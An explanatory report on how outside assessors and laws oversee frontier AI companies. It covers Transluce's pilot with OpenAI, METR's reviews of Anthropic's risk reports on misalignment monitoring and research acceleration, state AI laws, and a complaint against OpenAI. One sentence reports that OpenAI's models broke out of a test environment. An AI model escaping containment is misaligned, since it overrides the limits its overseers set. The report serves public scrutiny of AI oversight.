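Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its assessors' six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. The assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the interview list. Transluce can also request more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and it will publish what it asked for and what was refused. Transluce's complete findings go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, so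 the public would not learn of a problem with one of those models. OpenAI has said that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI also set out seven principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix findings before they are published. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that nobody told the safety team about a launch.

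Gyges doubts that the stronger arrangement at Anthropic is a real check, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many friendships with employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges the social ties, but it has publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence several times this year, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. The point about revocation is harder to answer, since Anthropic granted the access voluntarily.

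### What METR learned from evidence the public can't see

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The three METR researchers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

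METR's researchers did this review under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic did not redact anything. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a section on the review before internal deployment. The researchers could read about that process, but a report alone would not let them check whether it had happened before each deployment.

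METR saw much more for two assessments published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version it called a more than twofold speed-up plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

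METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so readers can't judge the evidence for themselves. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing.

In an earlier review from May, METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but largely because of other evidence.

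In each of these reviews, METR broadly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but had less confidence in the evidence. A company could likewise be right that its safety team hears about most releases but have weak evidence for it. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants outside investigators to focus on producing and publishing concrete evidence.

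The claim "Our safety team reviews all major releases" is also hard for an outsider to check. A company could instead report, for example, that "an independent search found 100 releases last quarter, and our safety team had notice of 90 of them". An outsider could check this, and it would reveal very little to a competitor.

### Legal duties

None of the main laws on frontier AI seems to require a company to tell its own safety team about a release. They mostly require companies to publish safety rules and report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the dates and duties for New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) gives those for Illinois.

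| Rules | In force | Main duties that affect notice |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two states, with an annual independent audit from 2028 |
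| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Underlying duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Send the regulator a risk report before putting a model on the market; arrange assurance for the board |

SB 53 comes closest to a duty to notify the safety team. A large developer's framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a frontier model or use one extensively in-house. Someone must therefore have assessed the risks before the decision. But neither this duty nor the law's reporting channel for staff would normally cover an ordinary chatbot feature.

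Deadlines for reporting incidents give companies a practical reason to keep safety staff informed. In New York a company will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a safety team that didn't know a feature was live may spend the first day finding out what it does and who built it.

Companies that sign the voluntary EU code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk management is adequate. Signatories can choose who that is, so an internal audit team would qualify.

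Illinois's audits could directly test whether safety teams are told about release decisions, if the auditors check server logs as well as policies. How useful the audits are will depend on their scope, and no company has to have one before 2028.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, says the company will assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

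OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had published evaluations of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. The gap was awkward because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment two months earlier.

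Anyone can confirm part of the complaint by reading the system cards, which contain no tiers. Their absence is decent evidence that OpenAI did not publish what its framework describes. A court would have to decide whether this broke the law, and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation.

The system cards don't show what happened inside OpenAI. The company may have assigned the tiers and kept them private, decided that its older evaluations were equivalent, or forgotten to assign them. Safety staff knew about Astra, since they had rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity. It is unclear whether anyone asked them for a loss-of-control tier before the launch. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, could demand the internal records that would show what happened.

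The law lets each company write its own rules and then holds the company to them, as Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out to Fortune. If a company's framework promised to tell its safety team about every release 13 working days ahead, failing to do so could break the law, so a cautious lawyer might advise leaving the promise out.
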